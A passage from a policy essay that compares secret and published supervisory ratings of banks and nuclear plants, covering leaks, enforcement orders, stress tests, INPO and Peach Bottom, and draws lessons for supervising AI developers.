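More generally, if *S* is the cost of supervision, *M* the market's reaction and *F* the fine, the bank will admit the loss only if its chance of getting caught is at least (*S* + *M*) / (*S* + *M* + *F*). Secrecy sets *M* to zero. In the example, publishing the rating raises the required chance from 29% to 50%. A supervisor that wanted to publish the rating and still have the bank admit the loss would have to investigate more thoroughly or raise the fine from $10 million to $15 million.

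In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), the financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt favour heavier penalties for banks that mislead supervisors. They point out that banks have reasons to do this even when ratings are secret, so supervisors need penalties anyway. They also object that Prescott leaves out any benefit from informed investors putting pressure on banks. Both points are fair, but a bank close to failure may be unable to pay a larger fine, and regulators may hesitate to impose one that would make it fail.

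Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, adds a complication that matters more for AI. In Prescott's model, the supervisor's actions toward the bank are also secret, but Berlin assumes that the market can see actions such as a halt to dividends or an order to raise capital. A weak bank then loses by admitting its weakness even if its examination results stay secret, so the regulator can get honest answers only by being lenient with some of the banks that admit they are weak.

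In Berlin's model, if sound banks never have to raise capital, the regulator must let off a share of confessing banks at least as large as the chance that a lie would succeed. A regulator whose checks expose 80% of lies has to let off at least 20% of the weak banks that confess, and one whose checks expose only 30% has to let off at least 70%. Investors know about this leniency and charge weak banks more to borrow, which makes confessing even harder.

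A regulator that publishes its results can't rely on honest answers from banks. It has to spend more on its own checks, and it makes some sound banks hold capital they don't need. But it doesn't have to be lenient in return for information. Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's own checks are inaccurate.

A supervisor of AI developers would probably begin with inaccurate checks, and the consequences of a bad grade, such as a postponed release, would be easy to see. Berlin's result suggests that confidentiality would then encourage less candour than its supporters expect, unless the supervisor was lenient with developers that admitted problems. But Berlin's model also assumes that a regulator with poor checks can still protect the public by making every bank hold more capital. A supervisor that learned little from AI developers could protect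 the public in a similar way only by holding back all of their AI models.

There is not much evidence for either model. Mehran and Spatt observe that there is little research on the costs and benefits of publishing examination results, and that only the agencies' own staff can study the ratings.

### Runs, late downgrades and misplaced trust

The oldest reason for secrecy is the fear of runs. *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline* (Mathewson, 1986) retells a story published in 1908 about a reputable New York bank. A newspaper reported that an employee had run off with a large sum, and that accountants were secretly working at night to find out how much was missing. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, though the employee was on sick leave and the supposed accountants were workmen repairing the fittings. The bank survived, but Mathewson thinks a smaller one might not have.

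If a false rumour could do that, a true report that the government had rated a bank 5 might do worse. The OCC still cites the risk of runs as a reason for controlling disclosure. But secrecy can't prevent every run. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money after the bank announced its own losses, while its downgrade to a 3 was still secret. An AI developer has no depositors who can all withdraw their money in a day. It might lose customers, investors and staff over a bad grade, but it would usually have time to respond.

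Secrecy is also supposed to make it easier for examiners to give bad ratings. The OCC worries that they would hold back criticism if publishing it could cause a bank to fail. An examiner who knew the rating would be published might well give a 3 instead of a 4.

But examiners are also slow to downgrade banks when ratings are secret. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that fear of being wrong often delays a downgrade for several quarters, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition. Examiners expect the bank to challenge a downgrade, perhaps with support from the examiners' own superiors, so they wait for overwhelming evidence. At large banks, they may repeatedly warn that a downgrade is coming instead of issuing one.

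Mehran and Spatt think publication would help, because analysts would notice a late downgrade and regulators would have to justify it, and Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge a version of this argument. But if examiners delay because they are afraid of being wrong in front of the bank, they may be more afraid of being wrong in public. They would be criticized for downgrading too late when a bank failed, and for downgrading unnecessarily when it survived. Since most banks rated 5 survive for at least three years, examiners would have many more chances to be embarrassed by a harsh grade than by a lenient one.

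Regulators have also argued that outsiders would misread the findings. In a 1955 court case, the acting Treasury secretary opposed releasing examination reports, arguing that the public could not tell important criticisms from trivial ones. That objection applies better to a long report than to a single number with a published definition, though the number can be misleading too. In *Banks Having Problems Need Better Identification and Disclosure*, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDIC had no specific, objective criteria for deciding which banks to put on its list of problem banks. It warned that people could misinterpret even the total number of banks on the list.

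A good rating may mislead people more than a bad one. First Republic Bank had a composite rating of 2 until it failed in 2023. If depositors had known that, some would presumably have felt safer leaving their money there. If ratings were public, investors might also do less research of their own, and supervisors would lose some of the information they get from share prices. Berlin cites work by Bond and Goldstein that models this effect. An AI developer with a published rating of 2 could use it in sales presentations, and customers might stop asking what the examiners had tested.

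These harms depend on how much outsiders would learn beyond what they can already guess, which is a good deal. In American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*, Bert Ely, a bank consultant, estimated that an analyst could get within one grade of a bank's composite rating from public data. Several firms sell imitation ratings, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has no access to the real ones, has used one of these products. The FDIC also publishes the combined assets of the banks on its problem-bank list, and when the total jumps, analysts look for a bank of the right size. An AI supervisor that published only the average grade of six developers would reveal almost as much.

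Outsiders can guess a bank's rating most accurately when its accounts show its condition. Their guesses fail when examiners have found something that the accounts leave out, which is also when publishing the rating would shock depositors most. For most banks in most years, publication would probably do less harm than regulators fear, but also less good than reformers hope.

### Who else secrecy protects

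Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, complained in 1966 that banking agencies maintained "systems of secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". Tahyar, who quotes the remark, thinks it is still accurate. Some secrecy protects financial stability, but much of it protects regulators from criticism. Outsiders see only a small part of what supervisors do, so they can't tell whether supervisors are too soft or too hard on banks. Banks can't easily compare their treatment either, because that would mean sharing confidential findings.

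Secrecy also leaves a bank unable to defend itself. If a politician or newspaper misstates what examiners found, the bank may know the correct version but have no right to disclose it, even if a regulator's own employee leaked the information.

Tahyar, a lawyer for banks, speaks for an industry with its own complaints about supervisors, but people who want tougher supervision make a similar case. In Federal Financial Analytics' *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*, Petrou was struck by how many obvious warnings examiners had missed or ignored at failed banks that inspectors general reviewed. Petrou would publish the composite rating but keep the examination report secret, so that analysts could see when a bank's rating didn't match its accounts.

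This would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank only if somebody had spotted the mismatch and trusted their own judgement over the examiners'. Most stock analysts looked at the same accounts and saw no reason to sell. Mehran and Spatt concede that publishing the ratings probably would not have saved the bank, because the ratings were wrong. Petrou's compromise would not remove Prescott's problem either, since the market would react to the rating whether or not it could read the report.

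Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, suggested a different compromise. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he wanted regulators to consider making large banks disclose serious examination findings, such as weak control systems, along with their managers' explanations. Investors could then judge the findings themselves rather than rely on a grade. An AI developer might have to disclose that examiners had found its monitoring inadequate, along with its plan for fixing it. But disclosing findings would discourage candour at least as much as publishing a grade would.

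The case for secrecy may also depend on whether banks are in crisis. Chaigneau, a finance researcher whose work the Smith School of Business describes, argues that regulators should disclose nothing about individual banks in good times, when depositors assume that most banks are healthy, but should publish results for each bank in a crisis, when depositors suspect all of them. This argument would justify both publishing stress-test results in 2009 and keeping routine ratings secret.

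### The borrowers' list of 1932

The clearest case of disclosure followed by runs involved the names of banks that had received government loans, rather than ratings. In 1932, President Hoover's administration set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks and other companies in trouble. A law passed that July appeared to require publishing the borrowers' names, though people disputed this reading at the time. Hoover maintained that he had been assured the names would stay confidential. But the RFC published the names of the banks that received loans, despite objections that this would reveal which banks were weak.

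The named banks often suffered runs afterward, according to Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of American money, which Mathewson cites. Other banks that needed help became reluctant to borrow. Friedman and Schwartz thought that publishing the names was one reason the RFC failed to slow bank failures from then on.

It is hard to say how many of these runs publication caused. Banks borrowed from the RFC because they were already short of cash, and depositors were also running on many banks whose names had never been published. A fair test would compare named borrowers with equally weak borrowers that were not named. Depositors also had more to lose than they do now, because Congress did not create federal deposit insurance until 1933. Since then, fully insured depositors have had little reason to run.

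The banks' reluctance to borrow is the more lasting lesson because it doesn't depend on deposit insurance. Banks turned down help that could have saved them because accepting it would have made them look weak. This roughly fits Prescott's argument, although the banks were avoiding a lender, not an examiner. An AI developer might similarly avoid asking a supervisor for help with a dangerous model if the request could become public.

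### The problem lists of 1976

In January 1976, the Washington Post reported across six columns of its front page that Citibank and Chase Manhattan, two of the country's largest banks, were on a secret list of problem banks. Citibank's chairman, Walter Wriston, flew back to New York from Jamaica that Sunday, and Chase's chairman, David Rockefeller, returned from Maine. Time reported that both felt they had to issue rebuttals at once.

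Within days, the Federal Reserve's chairman issued a statement about the Post's coverage of an examination of Chase (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Arthur F. Burns statement regarding Washington Post article*, 1976). A House subcommittee opened hearings on 20 January, published as *Regulation of Problem Banks* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1976). Newspapers also printed a problem-bank list dating from January 1975.

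Neither bank failed. Chase's earnings fell by 36% between 1974 and 1976, while those of the four other largest bank holding companies, including Citibank's parent, rose by between 12% and 31%, according to an old profile of Rockefeller reprinted by Fortune (2017). The same front page had named both banks, so the difference probably came more from Chase's weak loans than from the publicity.

Economists usually measure the effect of such news with an event study. They estimate how a bank's share price would have moved that day, given what the whole market did, and attribute the difference to the news. That difference is hard to interpret for 1976. The examination of Chase dated from July 1974, eighteen months before the Post wrote about it, and investors had since seen several sets of worsening accounts. If the share price barely moved, investors may not have cared what examiners thought, or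 they may have already worked it out. The press also named several banks at once. If that lowered the price of bank shares in general, a comparison with other banks would understate the effect of the news. Share prices also don't show whether large depositors left.

The published list was a poor guide to which banks would later be in trouble. In August 1976, the Federal Reserve refused to let Bankers Trust, the seventh-largest bank, make an acquisition, and publicly gave the bank's financial difficulties as the reason. *Financial problems claimed at big bank* (1976), an Associated Press story in the San Francisco Examiner, noted that Bankers Trust had not been on the January 1975 list. The refusal also shows why Berlin assumes that the market can see what regulators do, since a supervisor that keeps its grades secret can't always block a deal without giving a reason.

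### Wells Fargo and the later leaks

In 2017, the Wall Street Journal reported that examiners had downgraded Wells Fargo's management grade to a 3. A commentary on JD Supra, a website for lawyers' articles, argued that the bank was probably not the source, because only its directors and most senior executives would have known the grade and they had nothing to gain from leaking it. It suggested that the source was more likely a regulator, perhaps an examiner who considered the OCC too lenient, or someone in Congress who had received the information from the OCC. It also said the source was unlikely to be identified. Prosecutors seldom pursue such leaks unless someone has made money from them, partly because there is rarely a paper trail.

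Wells Fargo did not suffer a run after its management grade leaked, but the public already knew that its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, so a mediocre grade for its managers can't have surprised many people. The story mainly led to speculation about further enforcement. Later changes in the bank's deposits would not show how customers felt about the grade, because the cap on the bank's size also pushed large deposits elsewhere.

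Besides the Wells Fargo case, Tahyar lists other leaks from the decade after the 2008 crisis, many of them from inside the agencies. Someone gave Deutsche Bank's examination results to the Wall Street Journal. An examiner released 47.5 hours of recorded discussions about Goldman Sachs. An employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed a community bank's management rating to Goldman Sachs, which shows that a confidential rating can be valuable to a company that gets it before anyone else. During the crisis, a member of Congress posted Wachovia's examination report on a public website.

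More recent leaks were less specific. According to Mehran and Spatt, a press report in October 2023 revealed confidential information about the condition of regional banks, and another in July 2024 revealed that the OCC had given 11 of 22 large banks a 3 for operational risk and governance. They say neither report disturbed markets or caused a run, and conclude that the danger of runs is probably a myth.

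That conclusion goes too far. Mehran and Spatt give no figures for deposits or share prices, and depositors can't tell from a count of 11 out of 22 which banks to pull their money from. The Wells Fargo leak did name a bank, but it concerned a middling grade for one component at a large and profitable company. None of these cases shows what would happen if a newspaper reported that a bank as dependent on uninsured deposits as Silicon Valley Bank had just received a 5. They do suggest that moderately bad grades can become public without a crisis, which is somewhat reassuring for a supervisor of AI developers, who would have no depositors to worry about.

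The leaks are a bigger problem for the argument about candour. Most concerned the largest and best-known banks, whose grades make news. A frontier developer's grade would be at least as newsworthy, and its managers would consider this when deciding what to tell examiners. In the invented example above, the bank would stop admitting its loss once it thought the chance of a leak exceeded about 44%.

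## Publishing enforcement orders and stress tests

American regulators have also published some of their findings on purpose. A 1989 law made them publish formal enforcement orders against banks, and since 2009 they have published the results of stress tests, which estimate how the largest banks would cope with a severe recession. These disclosures are more useful to researchers than the leaks because they cover many banks over many years.

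### How enforcement orders became public

Bank regulators have issued enforcement orders since 1966, usually when gentler methods have failed, but generally kept them secret until 1989. Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks ever to fail, collapsed in 1984 and cost the FDIC $1.1 billion. The next year, the FDIC proposed to publish its orders so that depositors could put pressure on weak banks. Banks warned that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan, and it stalled.

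In August 1989, Congress responded to the collapse of many savings and loan associations with a law that required federal bank regulators to publish every final order and every later decision to change or end one.

That last requirement made it possible to study the years when orders were secret. For example, when regulators ended a 1987 order in 1990, they had to publish a document that named the bank and gave the order's original date. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) uses these documents to compare regulators' behaviour before and after the law. An early draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), covers 1,105 banks that received orders between 1985 and 1997 and 920 similar banks that did not.

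The method misses any order that regulators issued and ended before the law. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the number of missed orders by going back only four years, since regulators usually take two to four years to end an order. They later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

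### Regulators acted more often and sooner

The 2019 draft found that a bank in a given financial condition was five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public. That figure is probably too high, because any secret orders missing from the data would inflate it. But the published study also found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner.

Other changes may also have affected the results. Many banks were in trouble around 1990, and the same law raised the fines that regulators could impose. An earlier version of *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) found similar results when it left out the years just after the law and used 1994 to 1998 instead. The results also held up when it checked whether the savings and loan crisis or competition from savings institutions could explain them.

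Differences in newspaper circulation provide better evidence that publicity itself mattered. If regulators were reacting to public scrutiny, their behavior should have changed most where people were most likely to read about them. Chicago Booth reports that after the law, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with higher news circulation and acted 31% faster there. Those counties may differ in other ways, but a national banking crisis or a national increase in fines would not obviously produce this pattern.

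Regulators also changed their reasons for issuing orders. In the draft, when orders were secret, a bank at the 75th percentile for capital was almost as likely to receive one as a bank at the 25th. Once orders were public, the bank with more capital was only 0.55 times as likely to receive one as the bank with less. Bad loans and poor profits also came to matter more. Anyone can find these figures in a bank's accounts, so regulators were relying more on evidence that outsiders could check.

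This made their decisions easier to defend but not necessarily better, because they may have relied less on what only examiners knew. Kleymenova and Tomy cite a theory by Goldstein and Sapra that regulators may even collect less private information once their actions are public. An AI supervisor that had to publish its orders might concentrate on accidents already in the news and neglect a weakness that only its examiners had seen.

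The orders became harder to read. They grew 46% longer on average, used more boilerplate, and by one standard measure required another 5.5 years of education to understand. Although the public saw more orders, it may not have learned more from each one.

### How depositors and investors responded

Deposits fell 3% to 7% more after a public order than after a secret one, depending on how the 2019 draft matched the banks. The comparison covers the three years before and after each order, so it describes a slow loss of deposits rather than a run.

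The draft also compares banks under public orders with similar banks that had no order. The gap was much larger in this comparison, at 15% for insured deposits and 25% for uninsured ones. But publicity can't explain all of it, because a bank that has to raise its capital ratio may shrink on purpose, and it would do so under a secret order too.

*Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* found that the withdrawn deposits mainly went to other banks in the same and surrounding counties, and came back in the years after regulators ended the enforcement order.

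Gilbert and Vaughan (2001), in *Do depositors care about enforcement actions?*, found that depositors did not react to 87 enforcement orders announced by the Federal Reserve. They compared each bank with its peers before and after the announcement and saw no unusual withdrawals. The banks also did not have to pay unusually high interest to keep their depositors.

The two studies may disagree partly because most depositors never heard about the orders. Local newspapers covered only about 10% of the orders in Kleymenova and Tomy's sample, and deposits were much lower after an order at the banks that got coverage. The coverage may not have been the cause, because newspapers may have picked the banks in the worst trouble, and this test did not adjust for lasting differences between banks. Still, an order against a well-known AI developer would get far more attention than most of these orders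 did.

Share prices can react to an order before deposits do. Jordan, Rosengren and Peek studied how the market responded when regulators released supervisory information about troubled banks during a severe banking crisis. They concluded that disclosure was not destabilising and helped investors discipline the banks. This is fairly strong evidence against the banks' warning in 1985, because publication should be most dangerous in a crisis.

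But banks under public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders, and failed nearly nine months earlier, even though their capital ratios improved. If regulators were now intervening sooner, at banks in better condition, failures should have become less common. Kleymenova and Tomy blame the additional failures on the loss of deposits. Some of the difference may come from their data, because banks that failed under secret orders before 1989 would often be missing from it. Many of the public orders also date from the worst years of the crisis.

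Closing banks nine months sooner probably reduced the FDIC's losses if they were already beyond saving, but publicity did harm if it destroyed banks that would have recovered. The study can't separate the two groups. The effect on regulators looks better, because they had been slow to act and publicity made them faster. A public order against an AI developer would put similar pressure on its supervisor without the danger of lost deposits.

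Public orders also let outsiders monitor the regulator over time. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement?* (2026) discusses a count of the Federal Reserve's enforcement actions, which dropped sharply in 2020 and stayed low under both Biden and Trump. If the orders had been secret, few people outside the agency would have known about the drop. The count alone doesn't show whether banks became safer or supervisors became more lenient.

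### What investors learned from stress tests

Regulators first published stress-test results during the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls working at the Treasury in 2009, when officials improvised the test to restore confidence in American banks. They estimated how much each of the largest banks would lose if the recession got worse, and published each bank's results. The government also offered capital to banks that needed it. Depositors and investors therefore learned at the same time how large the losses could be and who would cover them.

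The test later became annual. The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to project each bank's losses, income and capital. It publishes the projections for each bank. Since 2020, the results have also helped set the stress capital buffer, extra capital that a bank must hold. A stress-test result is easier for outsiders to interpret than a CAMELS rating, because it estimates losses in a stated scenario and doesn't include an examiner's opinion of the managers.

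An ordinary event study averages share price movements across banks, so it can miss the effect of announcing stress test results. If three banks' shares return 2% more than expected and three return 2% less, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about all six banks. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) therefore measures the size of each difference from the expected return and ignores its direction.

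Flannery and colleagues found that share prices moved significantly more than usual when stress test results came out, and investors traded more shares. The effect seemed larger at riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that people did less of their own research once they could rely on the government's, a common worry about publishing ratings. A follow-up by Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller for the New York Fed concluded that the tests were still providing new information in 2016.

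These studies show that investors learned something, but not that the projections were accurate. Some of what investors learned was probably about what the regulator would do. A poor result can limit a bank's dividends, so its shares might fall even if investors disagreed with the Federal Reserve about the bank's condition.

### Publishing the test in advance

For years, banks wanted the Federal Reserve to reveal more about its models and to consult them about its scenarios. Publishing a test in advance is riskier than publishing the results afterwards, because banks can prepare for it.

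Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% of their value in a real recession, but the regulator's model predicts 5% for the first kind and 8% for the second. A bank that knows this can move $20 billion from the second kind to the first. Its projected loss falls by $600 million, and its required capital may fall too, but the bank is no safer. If all the large banks do the same, they end up holding the same loans, and one mistake in the model endangers the whole banking system.

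If the model is right, though, banks that study it will move into loans that actually lose less in a recession, which is an improvement. Publication also lets outsiders find the model's mistakes. The banks' trade associations argue that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan their capital.

The industry sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 to get more information and a greater say. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's staff asked its board to publish the models and the scenario design framework for public comment, in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). Barr (2025) opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicting gaming by banks and "illusory comfort" about the strength of the financial system.

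In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the scenarios for that year's test, which differed little from the drafts it had published in October. It also froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Governor Lisa Cook thought publishing the scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but that the freeze would limit this. Banks had less reason to game the test because it could not change their requirements.

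Barr, who voted against the freeze, argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that this was already happening because the frozen buffers were out of date. This objection differs from the one about gaming because it concerns the regulator, which will change its models less often if it has to consult the public about them.

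*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 results than in any test since 2020. That could reflect stronger banks, an easier scenario or more generous models. It is not good evidence of gaming, given the freeze.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its stress-test changes on 30 September 2026. The board voted six to one, with Barr dissenting. The rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The fullest account is Bao's (鲍) Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Each year, the Federal Reserve will invite comments on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. From 2028, it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much affecting their overall level. Barr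 expects them to weaken both the test and the banks.

Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, who would stop using the test to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would give banks less reason to game it but give examiners more discretion.

It is too early to know whether the new rules will make banks safer. Gaming is a more immediate danger in AI, because a developer can train a model on published test questions and raise its score without making it safer. A supervisor could publish its general methods, the results and any questions it no longer uses, but keep the current questions secret. It should also keep any consultation short enough to finish while the models it is testing are still current.

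### Publishing actions, old grades or totals

A supervisor can publish the actions it takes against a company without publishing the company's rating. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, recommends something close to this in Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024). He would publish the most urgent supervisory findings if fixing them would be costly or if they threatened a bank's profits or survival. He would also publish the agreements that stop a badly managed bank from making acquisitions or entering new businesses. He thinks ratings might be less useful because outsiders can't always connect them to a specific problem.

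Supervisors had issued dozens of findings to Silicon Valley Bank and restricted its expansion, but the public learned none of this before the bank failed because the 1989 law covers only formal orders. Under Dudley's plan, the restriction could have become public about six months before the run. Some depositors might then have left gradually, or the run might have happened sooner.

Dudley shares the OCC's worry that immediate publication would make supervisors hold back criticism. Kleymenova and Tomy found the opposite when formal orders were published, but they could not see the informal measures that stayed secret. If regulators had published those measures too, they might have criticised banks less.

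For AI developers, publishing formal actions seems the most promising compromise. A published reason for a delayed release would be better than rumours, and the supervisor could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. It could also publish the date of each company's last full examination. Mehran and Spatt point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether bank examinations are timely. Publishing the date would help outsiders judge this for AI companies without revealing their ratings.

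A second compromise is to publish grades after a delay. In the earlier example, the bank with a hidden loan loss would do better to admit it if the delay cut the cost of publication from $6 million to less than about $2.7 million. Old grades wouldn't help customers choose a current AI product, but researchers could compare them with what happened later, and examiners would know that outsiders would eventually check their work. After two or three years, most of the models involved might be out of use, though a bad grade could still embarrass a company with the same managers.

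The supervisor could instead publish only how many companies received each grade. This works in banking, where a total for thousands of banks reveals almost nothing about any one of them. With six AI developers, how well the totals concealed each company's grade would depend on how the grades were distributed. If all six received a 2, the totals would reveal every grade. If four received a 2, one a 3 and one a 4, there would be 30 ways to match the grades to the companies, but anyone who followed the industry could rule out many of them. A supervisor could reduce this problem by combining several years of grades in one total, but this would hide any recent change.

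## Confidential and public ratings of nuclear power plants

The nuclear industry's own safety body grades every American plant in confidence, and for most of the 1980s and 1990s the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published separate grades. Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more than banking does in two ways. It has few companies (in 2011, 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors), and its worst accidents are very rare but could harm a great many people.

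### How the industry grades its own plants

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Much of what outsiders know about INPO's grading comes from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That commission was considering whether oil companies should copy INPO.

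INPO inspects each site about every two years with a team of around twenty people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site watching how people run and maintain the plant, including how operators perform in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim only for compliance.

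INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. In 2011, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO keeps its grades from the public but shares them with the industry's leaders. Once a year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO announces only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award. A bank, by contrast, may not tell its competitors its rating.

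Executives care about each other's grades because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO that the oil spill commission quotes, describes an industry that united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The commission doubted that oil companies could copy the arrangement exactly, because they use more varied technology and would worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors. AI developers have the same problem with trade secrets, since an inspector on loan from a rival laboratory could learn very valuable training methods.

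The grades don't always stay confidential. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, told members in an online notice that their site was "an INPO 2 plant". In the notice, the scale runs from 1 to 4.

### Insurers and the regulator

INPO's grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power. It charges less for sites with top grades and requires its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's chief executive confirmed in 2010 that insurance costs take the grade into account, but these sources don't give the size of the discount. Bank regulators, by contrast, warned banks in 2005 not to show their ratings to insurers.

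NEIL's premiums can reward safety because an accident that endangers the public would normally wreck the plant too. An AI model could do great harm without damaging anything its developer owns. An insurer's premiums would give a developer the same incentive only if the policy covered harm to other people.

The NRC can see INPO's findings but makes little use of them. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the NRC had recently begun requiring its resident inspectors, who work at the plants, to read INPO's evaluation reports. The inspectors could not keep copies or base regulatory action on the reports. NRC staff said they usually knew about serious problems already, and they couldn't name a case in which they had used a report. Not keeping copies helps keep the reports confidential, since the Freedom of Information Act might require the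 NRC to release any document it holds.

INPO told GAO that publication would make utilities less candid and more defensive, and would lead them to aim for the legal minimum. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, later helped protect another kind of INPO document, its reports on incidents at plants. The court held in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) that information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not normally publish it.

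Private oversight partly displaced public oversight. In 1982, the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar ones. Over two years around 1990, the NRC also dropped about a dozen public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO found no sign that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, but it wanted the NRC to publish the notices anyway.

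### Peach Bottom

The best-documented INPO grades belong to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed them in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988), and that copy later became public.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1985 | Grades the plant 5 | |
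| June 1986 | | Issues a critical assessment and a $200,000 fine |
| October 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Lowers the grade to 5 | Rejects the company's account of the causes |
| January 1988 | Urges the board to bring in new managers | |
| April 1989 | | Allows the plant to restart |

INPO noticed the trouble early. After an inspection in December 1984, it told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that plant staff expected head office to overrule them if they tried. A year later it gave the plant the worst possible grade.

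The plant then kept running for fifteen months. On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the NRC ordered a shutdown a week later (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The events at Peach Bottom don't fit the claims in *Changing Business as Usual* that a 5 triggers a shutdown and that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order.

According to Pate's letter, the information came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to join the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers and, when that achieved nothing, went to the NRC. In the company's later interviews, people described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

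Operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so it had begun by about the end of October 1986, the month in which INPO inspected the plant and raised its grade. INPO did criticise the supervision of operators, but operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting team. The NRC also needed the tip to discover the sleeping, although it had been pressing the company about complacent operators for months. An AI supervisor might likewise learn more from a safe way for staff and contractors to report problems than from more frequent ratings.

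Before the shutdown, the company responded to confidential pressure with improvement plans but made no lasting change. Pate described its managers as defensive from the top down. Even in October 1987, with the plant idle, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

The NRC's order was much harder to ignore. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) reports a later NRC estimate that a shutdown costs between $249,000 and $310,000 a day. UCS's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* records that Unit 3, one of Peach Bottom's two reactors, stayed shut until 11 December 1989. At those rates, its 986 idle days would have cost roughly $250 million to $300 million. The NRC also proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then the largest in its history, and fined 33 operators individually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces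 Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to the board that the company's head office had caused the problems, that only plant staff had lost their jobs over them, and that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Several top executives then lost their jobs. But the company also needed the NRC's permission to restart, and the NRC had already rejected the company's explanation, so it's unclear how much INPO could have achieved alone.

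The Peach Bottom case may make secret grades look weaker than they are, because outsiders tend to hear about a secret grade only when something has gone wrong. INPO's chief executive said in 2010 that in its first fifteen years the institute had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they fixed safety problems. If so, private pressure sometimes worked without an order. INPO did not name the plants, so outsiders can't check those cases.

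### The regulator's public grades

The NRC was grading plants before the Three Mile Island accident. The scale ran from A to C, and even a C meant acceptable performance, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC. Three Mile Island had B's shortly before its accident. A scale without a failing grade could not have given much warning, though one accident doesn't prove that the grades were worthless.

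After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every one or two years, the NRC gave each plant separate grades in broad areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering. It wanted the grades to identify unacceptable performance, guide its use of inspectors and make its regional offices more consistent. Bank regulators had similar aims for CAMELS.

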